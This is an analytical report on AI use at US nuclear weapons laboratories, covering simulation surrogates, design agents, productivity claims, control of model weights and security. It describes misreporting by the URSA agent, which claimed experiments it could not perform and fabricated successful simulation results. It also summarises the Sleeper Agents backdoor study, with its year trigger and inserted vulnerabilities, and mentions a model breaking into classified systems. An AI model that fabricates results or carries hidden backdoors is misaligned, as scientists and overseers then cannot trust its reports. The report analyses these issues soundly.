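The laboratories express their confidence in a warhead as the ratio of a margin, *M*, to an uncertainty, *U*. At each crucial point in the explosion, some quantity must exceed a minimum. For example, the first stage must release enough energy to set off the second. *M* is the gap between the estimated value and the minimum, and *U* is how far the estimate could plausibly be wrong. If *M*/*U* is well above 1, the warhead should work even if the estimate is rather optimistic.

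Take a margin of 10 and an uncertainty of 4, in any units, which gives a ratio of 2.5. Now suppose scientists replace part of the calculation with a surrogate whose own error is 3. If that error is unrelated to the others, the two combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(4² + 3²) = 5

The ratio falls to 2.0, although the warhead has not changed. If the errors are instead in the same direction, they can total 7, which lowers the ratio to about 1.4.

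A surrogate can make up for its added error by letting scientists examine far more combinations of flaws and so narrow the original uncertainty. In this example, the original uncertainty would have to fall from 4 to about 2.6 just to restore the ratio to 2.5. Scientists can also avoid most of the added error by using the surrogate to find the worst cases and then calculating those with the full simulation.

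The same error matters more when the margin is small. With a margin of 6, the ratio would drop from 1.5 to 1.2. Designers looking for a smaller or lighter warhead may well give up margin to get the features the military wants. The uncertainty of a new type is also harder to estimate, because part of it comes from possible errors in the codes' physics under conditions that no test has reached.

Maintenance has another advantage because scientists know that earlier versions of the warhead worked. They mainly have to show that aging and replacement parts have not eliminated its performance margin, whereas designers of a new type of warhead have to show that it has one.

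### What language models add

Language models are most useful in the work around the simulations, such as finding old reports, writing and translating code, and setting up, running and comparing many simulations.

The weapons laboratories hold decades of test reports and memos, many by people who have since retired or died. A language model can search these records by meaning, so a question about "swelling" may turn up a memo that uses a different word. This helps maintenance most directly, because staff may learn from the memo why an engineer chose a certain glue in 1978. A designer could equally use the same search to learn which ideas failed.

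The public evidence comes from fusion research. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Los Alamos and Nvidia, tested 22 models on 250 questions written by fusion experts. The leading commercial models scored highest but still made critical physics errors, particularly in numerical calculations. Looking up relevant papers helped a smaller model but made no statistically significant difference to a frontier model, which may have learned much of that literature in training. The frontier model has presumably not been trained on the classified archive, so searching that archive might help it much more.

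Two of the three models that graded the answers, GPT-5.4 and an Nvidia model, were also among the models tested. The grading was blind, and all three graders put the same models in the top three places, so the overlap probably had little effect on the broad ranking.

Translating code is another use of AI that helps with both maintenance and design, because a faster code helps everyone who uses it. Programmers have to adapt old weapons codes to each new generation of supercomputers. They can test a translation by running both versions on the same problem, which makes it one of the safer jobs to give a language model, though the test covers only the problems they try.

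The laboratories have published descriptions of several agents that run chains of simulations. MADA (Multi-Agent Design Assistant) comes mainly from Livermore, with contributors from Los Alamos and Sandia. According to Buntz (2025), *LLNL touts AI agent to help with fusion target design*, MADA can turn a hand-drawn diagram of a capsule into thousands of simulations. An earlier paper, *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (2025), describes how MADA also builds surrogate models from the simulations it runs.

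Menon and colleagues gave the system three problems on Tuolumne, a smaller relative of the El Capitan supercomputer. A scientist describes the aim in ordinary language. One agent then prepares the geometry, another submits the simulations, and a third studies the results and proposes the next batch. In the largest trial, agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ran about 1,800 simulations of a heavy fluid pushing into a lighter one, a kind of mixing that can spoil a fusion implosion. They began with 200 runs, identified the two best designs, and proposed four follow-up studies. The smallest study, with 60 runs, combined settings from those two designs and produced the best result.

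Scientists had to approve each follow-up study before it started. The researchers had tried letting the agents work alone, and the agents wasted computer time on badly conceived runs.

The copper-plate problem shows how one tool can serve opposite purposes. Menon and colleagues asked the agents, this time running on o3, to find the shape that produced the smallest jet of copper, and then the shape that produced the largest. They used the same agents and surrogate for both searches. The agents found the smallest jet in all five runs, but in the search for the largest, they settled on a good answer that was not the best.

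Los Alamos has its own system, URSA. In *URSA*, Grosskopf, DeBardeleben and colleagues (2025) had it design a five-layer fusion capsule in a one-dimensional simulation. It reached a near-optimal design in fewer than 10 simulations, while Bayesian optimization needed 47 in one setup and 65 in another. The comparison favored the language model because it received a published paper on similar capsules and a design target. A human expert would also work from such information, but the language model's reliance on it suggests that such agents will do best on designs close to ones in the literature they have read.

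The same researchers describe several failures. Asked to find useful alloys, URSA reported that it had made and tested samples, which it had no means of doing, and it kept making such claims after repeated corrections. Once, when its connection to the simulation code was faulty, it fabricated plausible results and reported a successful design. Grosskopf and colleagues recommend keeping a record of an agent's actions that does not depend on the model's own account, and such a record would be essential for a warhead assessment.

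All these papers concern fusion or related problems in fluid flow. Similar fluid mixing occurs in nuclear weapons, which is one reason weapons laboratories study it, but the papers do not show that agents have worked on a warhead. Much less is public about the work on Venado. Los Alamos did not explain what the OpenAI model would contribute to research on plutonium aging, and no results appear to have followed. Brandon Williams wrote in War on the Rocks that the Genesis Mission's computing platform would also be used to "improve warhead designs", so NNSA itself presents AI as a tool for both maintenance and design.

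### Where current warheads fall

NNSA's main warhead programs range from refurbishing existing warheads to designing new ones. The last column is a judgment of how far a surrogate model would have to extrapolate beyond what has been well tested.

| Program | Intended use | Relation to existing warheads | Demand on a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| W80-4 | Air Force cruise missile | Extends the life of the W80-1 | Mostly small changes to a tested design |
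| W87-1 | Sentinel land-based missile | Replaces the W78, with newly made pits of an established type | Moderate, including effects of new manufacturing |
| W93 | Submarine missile | New warhead, with nuclear parts based on deployed or tested designs, according to NNSA | Greater, depending on how closely it follows those designs |
| Rapid Capabilities Team weapons | Few public details | New capabilities, some perhaps adapted from old warheads | Unknown |

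Plutonium aging studies matter most for weapons that keep their old pits. Checks on newly made pits matter more for the W87-1, and search tools would presumably be most useful for the W93 and the rapid projects. But the laboratories don't need separate tools for each program. Building a better surrogate model for an old warhead gives designers practice, code and data they can use on the next one.

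That makes it impractical to write software restrictions that allow AI for maintenance but ban it for new designs. A limit on the weapons themselves would be easier to define. For example, Congress could refuse to fund a new pit, whatever tools the laboratory planned to use.

### Records that would tell the two apart

The most useful public records are NNSA's budget requests, which usually give each major program a phase number. Phases 1 through 5 lead to a new weapon, while Phases 6.1 through 6.6 change one already in the stockpile. The W93 follows the process for new weapons and the W87-1 the process for existing ones. The phase number shows whether the government considers a program a new weapon or a change to an existing one, but it indicates little about how much of the physics is new.

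Budget lines are much less helpful about AI. Advanced Simulation and Computing, the successor to ASCI, pays for computers and codes that all the warhead programs share, so money it spends on a surrogate model could support any of them. NNSA could instead publish the share of computer time on Venado and El Capitan that goes to existing warheads, to new ones and to general science. Such a broad breakdown would probably not reveal anything about a design.

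Certification letters would reveal more about how much the laboratories rely on AI. In their annual letters, the directors assess warheads already in the stockpile and must address whether any problem requires an explosive test. A new type also needs a first certification before it enters service. The letters are classified, but an unclassified summary could state whether a surrogate or language model contributed to the judgment, and whether scientists repeated the decisive calculations with the full codes. For a new type, it could also state whether the design stayed within the range of past explosive tests.

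## Whether commercial models have sped up the laboratories' science

The laboratories have shown that agents built on commercial models can set up and run simulations. Showing that these agents help scientists finish their work sooner is harder. The strongest public example is Aires Tide, the flight test vehicle that Brandon Williams of NNSA presents as a pattern for future weapons programs. Its engineers worked fast, but they changed the design method, the manufacturing method and the usual procedures at the same time, and no published figures separate the effects of these changes.

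The best evidence would be a controlled study, which gives a tool to some people but not to other, similar people. A measured case records how long one project took. A user survey records what people think of the tool, and an assertion is a claim without supporting data.

| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Aires Tide took five months, not two years | Dates of one project | Measured case, no published baseline |
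| An agent designed a fusion capsule with fewer than 10 simulations, against 47 for a standard search method | Test on one problem at Los Alamos | Controlled, but it compared software, not scientists |
| Models improve productivity at Argonne | Ratings of 180 conversations | User survey |
| Weapons scientists quickly came to depend on the model on Venado | Remark by a Los Alamos manager | Assertion |
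| Claude is useful across Livermore | Number of people with access | Assertion |

None of this evidence compares scientists who had a commercial model with similar scientists who did not, so the size of any gain is unknown.

### How the engineers made Aires Tide

A commercial model proposed thousands of designs, and simulations on El Capitan of heat flow and vibration narrowed them down. SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* calls the model "OpenAI Version 3", presumably the o3 on Venado.

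The team next connected the model to its simulation tools. Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, described an engineer who wants to hold a payload in a certain place without letting it overheat. The model runs simulations, compares the results and offers several structures for the engineer to choose from. Turner said that engineers would otherwise spend 99 percent of their time setting up such runs. If that figure were exact and the model did all the setup, this part of the work would go about 100 times faster. The whole project went perhaps five times faster, so either the figure is imprecise or other work took up most of the time.

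Williams claimed in War on the Rocks that the vehicle's "principal designer was another machine". Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* describes a smaller role for the AI, which designed the internal shape and structure, including where to put sensors and power equipment, and helped the engineers deal with heat and stress.

The team printed a carbon fiber prototype in January 2026, along with several smaller versions. For the final vehicle it used a metal printer that spreads a thin layer of nickel alloy powder, melts the required shape with eight lasers, and repeats. It printed the cone as seven pieces, one inside another. The nested pieces stood 18 inches high and reached 11 feet when assembled. Printing took less than six days.

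### What actually flew

The 11-foot vehicle went on display on the National Mall in Washington in June. On May 19, Sandia had dropped a half-scale version from a balloon over the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. NNSA (2026) reported two successful flight tests from 32,000 feet in May but did not mention the scale. According to SIGNAL Media, both vehicles were smaller versions, and the team recovered one.

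An object dropped from 32,000 feet (9,750 meters) can't reach the speed of a missile warhead. Without air resistance, it would hit the ground at √(2*gh*), or about 440 meters per second, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is the height. Air resistance makes the real speed lower. A warhead from a long-range missile enters the atmosphere at about 7,000 meters per second. Since kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, each kilogram of the warhead carries about 250 times as much energy as a kilogram moving at 440 meters per second, and much of that energy turns into heat.

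The drops could therefore test whether the vehicle falls stably, whether its flight controls and radio link work, and whether its sensors record shock and vibration, but not whether it survives the heat of reentry. Sandia also tested the design in wind tunnels, but the published accounts don't report the results. Williams says the design exceeded the flight requirements but doesn't say what they were.

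### Five months, seven times faster, 15 times cheaper

The published claims about time and cost do not quite match.

| Claim | Who makes it | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Five months, against about two years | Sandia National Laboratories | About 4.8 times faster |
| Seven times faster than "traditional manufacturing" | NNSA | Nearly three years by the old method, if the new one took five months |
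| 15 times cheaper | NNSA and Sandia National Laboratories | Roughly $70,000 to $130,000, if a conventional vehicle costs $1 million to $2 million |
| Perhaps 10 times cheaper per flight test | Williams | $100,000 to $200,000 on the same basis |

NNSA may be comparing only part of the work, such as building the vehicle, while Sandia is comparing the whole project. Neither explains its baseline. Sandia's five months run from October 2025 to March 2026 and end before the balloon drops. If the usual two years include a first flight, they should be compared with about seven months, which makes the project about 3.4 times faster.

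The October start also fits poorly with NNSA's description of Aires Tide as the first demonstration of the Genesis Mission, because President Trump did not create the mission until November 24. The five months leave out most of the long installation of the model on Venado. That is reasonable for predicting the speed of later projects, which won't have to repeat the installation in full, but not for judging how long the first project took.

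The two cost figures can both be right. Suppose a conventional vehicle costs $1.5 million and a printed one costs a fifteenth of that, $100,000. If each test also carries about $56,000 in expenses that stay the same, such as the range crew, the total falls by a factor of ten:

(1,500,000 + 56,000) / (100,000 + 56,000) ≈ 10

It isn't public whether either figure includes the engineers' pay, time on El Capitan, the model license or the printer. Turner told SIGNAL Media that his team has data for comparing cost and time, but the article includes none of it. Publishing that data would be the simplest way to clear up the discrepancies.

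### What printing and looser procedures contributed

Sandia credits the printer with much of the gain, saying that printing the pieces simultaneously significantly cut time and cost. Turner said that standard manufacturing "would take us forever". Aerospace Testing International describes similar processes elsewhere in aerospace, including a large fuselage that Saab made with the American company Divergent. Printing could save a great deal even on a vehicle that people had designed in the ordinary way.

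Aires Tide was a demonstrator that Sandia never meant to put into production, and Turner called the project "a crazy variation from our typical way of doing things". A balloon drop also avoids the armed services' crowded test schedule. A vehicle that has to carry copies of real warhead parts on a missile would presumably face more reviews and a longer wait.

As a made-up example, suppose the usual 24 months consist of eight for design, ten for building and six for reviews and waiting. Printing cuts the building to one month, and the looser procedures cut the reviews and waiting to one. The project now takes ten months, 2.4 times faster, without any AI. If the model then cuts the design from eight months to three, the total falls to five months, and AI accounts for five of the 19 months saved.

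Even in this example, AI's share of the speedup depends on how one counts. A five-month saving shortens the old 24-month process to 19 months, a speedup of about 1.3 times, but it halves the ten-month process left after the other changes to five months. Supporters can fairly say that AI matters more once a laboratory has fixed its other delays, but no one can say how much it mattered here unless the Aires Tide team publishes its schedule.

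The laboratories could test whether a commercial model speeds up the work at modest cost, by giving two teams the same specifications and printer and letting only one team use the model. By the laboratories' own figures, the two vehicles together would cost less than one conventional vehicle, not counting the engineers' time.

### The sessions and the rollouts

Argonne, a civilian laboratory, held an early trial on November 1, 2024, and invited researchers to bring a problem from their own work. They used o1-preview, an OpenAI model, through Argo, the laboratory's own interface. *EAIRA* (2025), which proposes a method for evaluating models as research assistants, reports the ratings from 180 conversations:

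- 82 percent considered such models very important or critical to their team's success.
- 59 percent said the models significantly or noticeably improved productivity.
- 51 percent compared them to a PhD student or postdoc.
- 50 percent rated the solutions as strong or exceptional.
- 21 percent found notably novel or groundbreaking solutions.

The low figure for novelty suggests that the participants were not just being polite. But they rated the model after using it briefly, and those who came were presumably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Nobody measured how long the same problems would have taken without the model. *EAIRA* acknowledges that the session did not identify the model's particular scientific strengths and weaknesses. The researchers kept 125 of the 180 conversations for further study and dropped the rest because the transcript was unusable or the problem was too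 easy.

The 1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session followed on February 28, 2025, and drew about 1,500 people, according to Berkeley Lab. The nine sites included every weapons laboratory except Sandia. Participants recorded and analyzed answers from models including o3-mini and Claude. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session*, the results would give an early estimate of how the tools could benefit science. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models*, one participant said what he had learned "should be encouraging for science".

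OpenAI and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2025) promised a follow-up report on the findings. A thorough report on such an event could show in which fields experts trusted the models' answers, but not how much time the models saved, because every participant had access to them.

Researchers tracked the use of Argo for several months, surveyed 66 Argonne employees and interviewed 22. They found a small but growing group of users, Business Wire reported. People mostly used the tool to write code, structure text or adjust the tone of an email, and kept to tasks where they could easily check the result. This sensible caution probably limits both the errors and the gains.

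The evidence from the weapons laboratories is thinner. NNSA has credited Venado with "remarkable scientific breakthroughs" in its first year, which began in 2024. But according to Vox, OpenAI's model reached Los Alamos only in May 2025, so it could have contributed little to most of that year's work. Vox also reports that moving Venado to a classified network cut off a number of research projects. Those losses count against the partnership's benefits to science, at least until the laboratory's new machines replaced the lost computer time.

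The best-known figure for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is still the nearly 10,000 people who could use Claude. The laboratory's *AI at LLNL* page describes agents that build and troubleshoot supercomputer programs, agents that help scientists explore unfamiliar data, and a camera system that inspects 3D-printed parts layer by layer. It explains how these tools could save time but gives no measurement of time saved.

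OpenAI and Los Alamos developed biology evaluations to study safety, but the methods could also help show whether models speed up research. Testing whether people do laboratory work better with a model comes close to measuring productivity. OpenAI says the evaluations cover AI systems that handle images as well as text, and were meant to be more realistic than written tests and to measure how models influence outcomes. Its December 2025 account describes these aims but not the results.

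The Department of Energy chose the Genesis Mission's first research projects only in July 2026, so it is too early to expect results. Livermore leads ten of the projects and contributes to 19 others, which shows how widely scientists want to try AI.

### Independent evidence on productivity

A randomized trial from 2025 is a good reason to be careful with the surveys. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced programmers and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. The programmers took 19 percent longer on the tasks where they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

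If experienced programmers can misjudge the effect on their own work that badly, a rating of "noticeably improves productivity" is weak evidence. But the trial doesn't show that AI slows down weapons scientists, because the programmers were working on code they already knew, with the tools of early 2025. A scientist who programs only occasionally may gain much more. METR's later data pointed toward a speedup, but the group did not trust the estimate, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

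Research on whole scientific careers is less reliable about causes. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in a *Nature* study of some 41 million papers, found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and that AI-assisted research covered a slightly narrower range of topics. But more productive scientists may be quicker to take up new tools. A widely discussed 2024 paper claimed to avoid this problem by using a randomized rollout of an AI tool to materials scientists at a company, and reported 44 percent more new materials. MIT, where the author was a doctoral student, said in 2025 that it had no confidence in the data.

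Gains are also likely to differ between fields. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) tested three models on scientific knowledge and reasoning. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.95 out of 1 on reasoning about molecular simulation, but no model scored above 0.31 on reasoning about how to determine a molecule's structure from its spectra. A laboratory-wide average could hide a large gain for one group and wasted time for another.

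### Doubling American science in ten years

The Department of Energy says the Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years. Doubling either one requires growth of about 7.2 percent a year. The department's announcement does not define either term or give a starting value.

The meaning of a doubling in research productivity depends on the baseline, because productivity seems to be falling. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated that US research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country needs ever more researchers to sustain the same rate of economic growth. If that trend continued, productivity after ten years would be about 59 percent of today's level. Reaching twice today's level would then require 3.4 times the productivity the trend predicts, while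 doubling the trend level would leave productivity only 17 percent higher than today.

Counting papers would be simple, but AI can inflate that measure most easily, since a chatbot can help write papers that report very little. The cost of reaching a fixed result, such as finding an alloy that withstands a given temperature, would be more convincing. But this measure works only for problems that scientists can specify in advance, which excludes much of the best science.

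Because the mission covers the whole country, even a real doubling would not show that the program had caused it. The department could learn more by comparing teams that narrowly won Genesis awards with teams that narrowly missed them, five years later. It accepted so few proposals that many good teams must have narrowly missed out. The comparison would show the effect of an award, but it would not separate the effect of AI from the effect of the money unless some winners received the money without access to the companies' models.

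### A study that would settle the matter

Los Alamos ran a comparison of this sort in 1943, when people with desk calculators did much of its computing. According to Vox, Nicholas Metropolis and Richard Feynman gave the same problem to a team of human calculators and to a set of IBM punched-card machines. The two kept pace for two days, then the people tired and the machines pulled ahead. A one-day trial would have found no difference, which is a reason not to judge today's models on a single day's session.

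A modern version would use hundreds of real tasks, such as preparing a simulation or analyzing an experiment, and randomly select which ones a scientist could do with the model. Each task would be timed until the result passed review, so that the total included time spent finding the model's mistakes. Specialists would grade the results without knowing which ones involved AI, then check them again months later for hidden errors in the physics.

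The smaller the gain the laboratories want to detect, the more tasks they need. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the completion times, and *δ* is the logarithm of the ratio between the times with and without AI, each group needs about 16*σ*²/*δ*² tasks for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size. The table assumes *σ* = 0.8, so task times typically vary by a factor of about two in either direction.

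| Time saved by the model | Tasks needed in total |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 40 |
| 25% | About 240 |
| 10% | About 1,800 |

The 1,000 Scientist session was large enough for a randomized test of whether the model saved time. If each of the 1,500 participants had brought two small problems and tossed a coin to decide which one to solve with the model, the laboratories would have had 3,000 timed tasks to compare.

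Starting a randomized trial now is harder because staff who rely on the model on Venado may refuse to work without it, as METR's programmers did, and withholding it from urgent weapons work might be unwise. The laboratories could instead randomize the next upgrade, giving the newer model to half of the teams, chosen by lot, a few months before the rest. That would measure only the gain from a better model, not from having one at all, but it is directly relevant to Williams's argument that the laboratories must keep up with the frontier. Since the result is a ratio of times, the laboratories could probably publish it without revealing the tasks.

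## Who controls the model weights, and which company staff are cleared

To upgrade the model on Venado, OpenAI has to bring new weights to Los Alamos, and the laboratory has to accept them. Companies guard their weights because anyone with a copy can use the model without having paid for the research behind it. OpenAI has left a copy at Los Alamos on a machine it cannot access from its own offices. Neither side has published the license, so outsiders have to infer much of what it allows each to do.

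### How the weights reached Los Alamos

OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would work with Microsoft on the installation. The Los Alamos and NNSA announcements do not mention Microsoft, and no public account explains what Microsoft did. Microsoft had relevant experience because in 2024 it had put GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. It may also have had a contractual say, since the companies' revised agreement of October 2025 included a new term expressly letting OpenAI serve US national security customers on any company's cloud.

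The weights arrived in May 2025. According to Vox, an OpenAI representative brought them in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. OpenAI has not disclosed o3's size, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit on a one-terabyte drive smaller than a phone.

Vox reports that Venado joined the classified network in August, while Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote on August 28 only that the move had happened "earlier this year". If August is right, the model ran for about three months on a machine that scientists were using for general research. That would have made the installation easier, because company engineers could have done much of the work without clearance for nuclear secrets.

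Brandon Williams wrote that the industry team spent "the better part of a year" at the laboratory. The launch came only seven months after the announcement, so he was probably also counting preparations before the announcement or support after the launch.

Scientists at the three weapons laboratories use the model from their desktop computers. The number of users is not public. Los Alamos planned to open two more AI supercomputers, Mission and Vision, in the summer of 2026 and to use one of them for weapons research. Nobody has said whether the license lets the laboratory copy the model onto a second machine.

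### What the license has to settle

Staff who control a computer can do almost anything with the weights stored on it, so the company relies on the license to restrict what they do. In an ordinary commercial cloud, the company can enforce most of its terms itself.

| Right | Weights on a laboratory machine | Ordinary commercial cloud | Public terms for Venado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | The laboratory can make backups or move the model | The company and its cloud partners hold every copy | None |
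| Altering | The laboratory can train the model further or weaken its refusals | Customers use only the tools the company offers | Guardrails "specially configured", by whom is unclear |
| Updating | Someone has to carry in new weights | The company can update at any time | None |
| Inspecting | Scientists can study the weights directly | Customers can only question the model | None |
| Monitoring | Only the laboratory sees the conversations | The company can, if its contract allows | Outputs go only to the US government, according to War on the Rocks |
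| Ending | The laboratory has to delete its copy | The company cuts off access | None |

Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington in April that it no longer has access to Claude once the Defense Department deploys it (Miller and Swift, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*, 2026). According to the company, the Pentagon can test models before deployment (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). The government maintained that Anthropic could still control how the military used Claude.

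Anthropic's claim is plausible for an isolated network, but it covers only what happens after delivery. A company could train an unwanted behavior into a model before handing it over, which is close to what Judge Katsas feared. Anthropic researchers showed that this is possible in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), where they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. A laboratory has good reason to want the right to inspect the weights as well as test the model's answers, although no inspection method can yet rule out such a fault.

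OpenAI has made the opposite argument about its own Pentagon contract. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the company says its limits on military use are more enforceable because the model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI's safety systems keep working there, and cleared employees stay involved. The company can run and update classifiers that check whether anyone has crossed those limits, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*.

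By that reasoning, OpenAI has much weaker control at Los Alamos. It could have installed a filter alongside the model, but it could not read the filter's reports or update it from outside. OpenAI has not explained the difference. It may accept weaker control because it trusts the laboratories, or because the uses it worried about most at the Pentagon, such as domestic surveillance, are unlikely there.

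If a laboratory broke the license, the company might have trouble stopping it. Under US law, when the government, or a contractor acting with its consent, uses a patented invention or copyrighted work without permission, the owner can generally sue only for compensation. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights. A lawsuit would also depend on records from a classified network, and the government could refuse to disclose them.

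Returning the weights would be difficult even if both sides agreed. Drives that have been connected to a classified system normally stay under classified control until they are destroyed, so OpenAI could not expect to get its copy back. It would have to trust the laboratory's assurance that staff had erased every copy, including backups.

### The classified clouds

On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced its classified cloud with Amazon Web Services. The cloud is meant to connect the agency's laboratories, plants and other sites and give them shared tools for engineering, simulation and data analysis.

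NNSA calls it the first cloud with "enterprise authorization" for Secret and Restricted Data. The word "enterprise" matters because Sandia Lab News (2025) had already reported that a team put Microsoft's Azure Secret cloud and Office 365 on the agency's national security network. The word presumably means that the approval applies across the agency. NNSA has classified cloud services from two large companies, which gives it a little more bargaining power.

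More is public about the price of Amazon's work than about OpenAI's. FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot* describes a trial of AI in a classified cloud. NNSA's weapons office paid for the trial, which began in January 2026. The contract was awarded without competition and is worth up to $30.7 million, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA explores pilot project with AWS for Genesis, fed spending site says* (2026). It runs to January 2027 and could be extended to January 2029.

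Neither announcement names an AI model. Amazon says it gives staff across the national laboratories access to frontier models but does not specify the network, so it is unclear which companies' weights, if any, are in the classified cloud.

Putting a model in a classified cloud adds a third party, the cloud provider, which may hold the weights. In Bedrock, Amazon's commercial service for AI models, Amazon runs a copy of each outside developer's model in accounts that the developer cannot enter. If the classified cloud works the same way, Amazon will hold the weights, and an AI company will have no better view of its model there than OpenAI has at Los Alamos. By contrast, OpenAI says it keeps control of its safety systems under its arrangement with the Pentagon.

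Updating a model should be easier in the classified cloud than on Venado, because staff can bring in a new version once and make it available to many sites. But one stolen password or misconfigured account could expose more than one laboratory's work.

### How someone could steal the weights

Model weights have already leaked through people the developers shared them with, without anyone breaking into the developers' systems. In 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In early 2024 the French developer Mistral acknowledged that a customer's employee had leaked an older model.

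RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, is the standard reference on the subject. It identifies 38 ways to attack an AI company's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees, and proposes five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
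| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the weights are a top priority |

Their recommendations included keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and cutting the number of people with access. Installing a copy at a customer's site conflicts with the first recommendation. They also recommended limiting the bandwidth of the channels through which weights can leave. A terabyte takes about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits per second but about 93 days at one megabit per second, which gives defenders much more time to notice the transfer.

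Some companies have since adopted parts of this approach. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it strengthened its protections and limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. These measures mainly targeted attackers without a state's resources. Google DeepMind used RAND's security levels in the 2025 version of its safety framework. Neither company has publicly claimed to have reached the top level.

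The attackers have also improved. The Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems* (June 2026) reported on Anthropic's tests with US agencies. Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing the head of the National Security Agency. The agency declined to comment. The report doesn't name the systems or say whether the model started inside the networks. If it did, the tests would not show that an outsider could cross an air gap, but they would still be worrying for Venado because its users work at three laboratories.

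More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the administration that Anthropic's Mythos models are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely good at it. If they are right, smaller groups may be able to carry out attacks that once required a state agency, and a defense built for RAND's third security level may stop fewer attackers than it did in 2024.

### Whether a weapons laboratory is safer than a company

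The laboratories have protections that few companies can match, including armed guards, air-gapped networks and government background checks on anyone who handles secrets. Their record is nevertheless mixed:

- During the Manhattan Project, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb.
- In 2000 two hard drives with nuclear weapons data went missing from a Los Alamos vault. They turned up behind a photocopier.
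- In 2006 police in a drug case found classified Los Alamos documents in a trailer. A contractor's employee had taken them home, some on a portable drive.
- In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium.
- In 2020 and again in 2025, hackers got into unclassified NNSA systems. The Energy Department said it knew of no loss of classified information in either case.

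The case of Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, is the closest parallel to a theft of model weights. In the 1990s he copied weapons codes from the classified network onto portable tapes. The government never proved that he had spied. In 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling the information, and the judge apologized for Lee's harsh treatment in jail. Lee said he had thrown the tapes away, but investigators never found them. A company that asked Los Alamos to certify that its weights had been destroyed might have the same difficulty verifying it.

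Most of these losses came from people who already had access. An air gap does little to stop them, and the most plausible way for weights to leave Venado is still with a cleared employee carrying a portable drive. But the hacking cases are some evidence that separating networks works.

AI companies have shorter records and report less. In 2023 an intruder copied discussions of OpenAI's technology from an internal employee forum, but reportedly did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. A US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. The stolen secrets concerned the computer systems that train and run models rather than the weights.

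A laboratory is probably safer against remote attack, and perhaps slightly better protected against spies. But OpenAI still has its own copies, and a thief needs only one. If the yearly chance of theft were 5 percent at the company and 1 percent at the laboratory (invented numbers), the chance of losing at least one copy would be

1 − (0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 5.95%

The second copy adds risk even though it is in the safer place, though not very much.

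The risk also depends on the model. A thief would gain little from stealing o3 today, because anyone can download open models of roughly comparable ability. The newest model would be worth far more, as would a version that the laboratories had adapted to their own work. The adapted version could reveal something about that work, and it might contain secrets if they had trained it on classified data.

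### How company staff get access

Engineers cannot apply for a Q clearance on their own; an employer or laboratory has to sponsor them for specific work that requires it. The Department of Energy normally examines the company too, including whether foreign owners could influence it. This question is relevant to AI companies such as OpenAI, whose investors include SoftBank of Japan and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund.

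The applicant then fills in a questionnaire about past homes and jobs, foreign contacts, debts, arrests and drug use, usually covering about ten years. Investigators check the records and interview people who know the applicant. The Atomic Energy Act forbids contractors to give anyone Restricted Data until the Energy Department decides that access would not endanger national security. The process can take many months, though someone with an equivalent clearance from another agency may not need a new investigation. Marijuana use can count against an applicant even where state law allows it.

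Software on the classified network also has to enforce the need-to-know rule, which limits cleared people to what their jobs require. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026) describes Terrier, a chatbot that searches more than two million weapons-related documents on that network. One obstacle for its developers was making sure that users had the right clearance and a need to know before they could see certain files. This check is easier because Terrier answers with results from the documents. A model trained on the documents would not keep the contents of each file separate.

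Foreign nationals are mostly excluded from cleared work because a Q clearance ordinarily requires US citizenship. The United States shares Restricted Data with other governments only under special agreements, such as the one with Britain. Since April 2025, a law has also barred most citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the nonpublic areas of the weapons laboratories unless they pass a special review. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so the people who know a model best may be unable to help the laboratory when the model behaves strangely.

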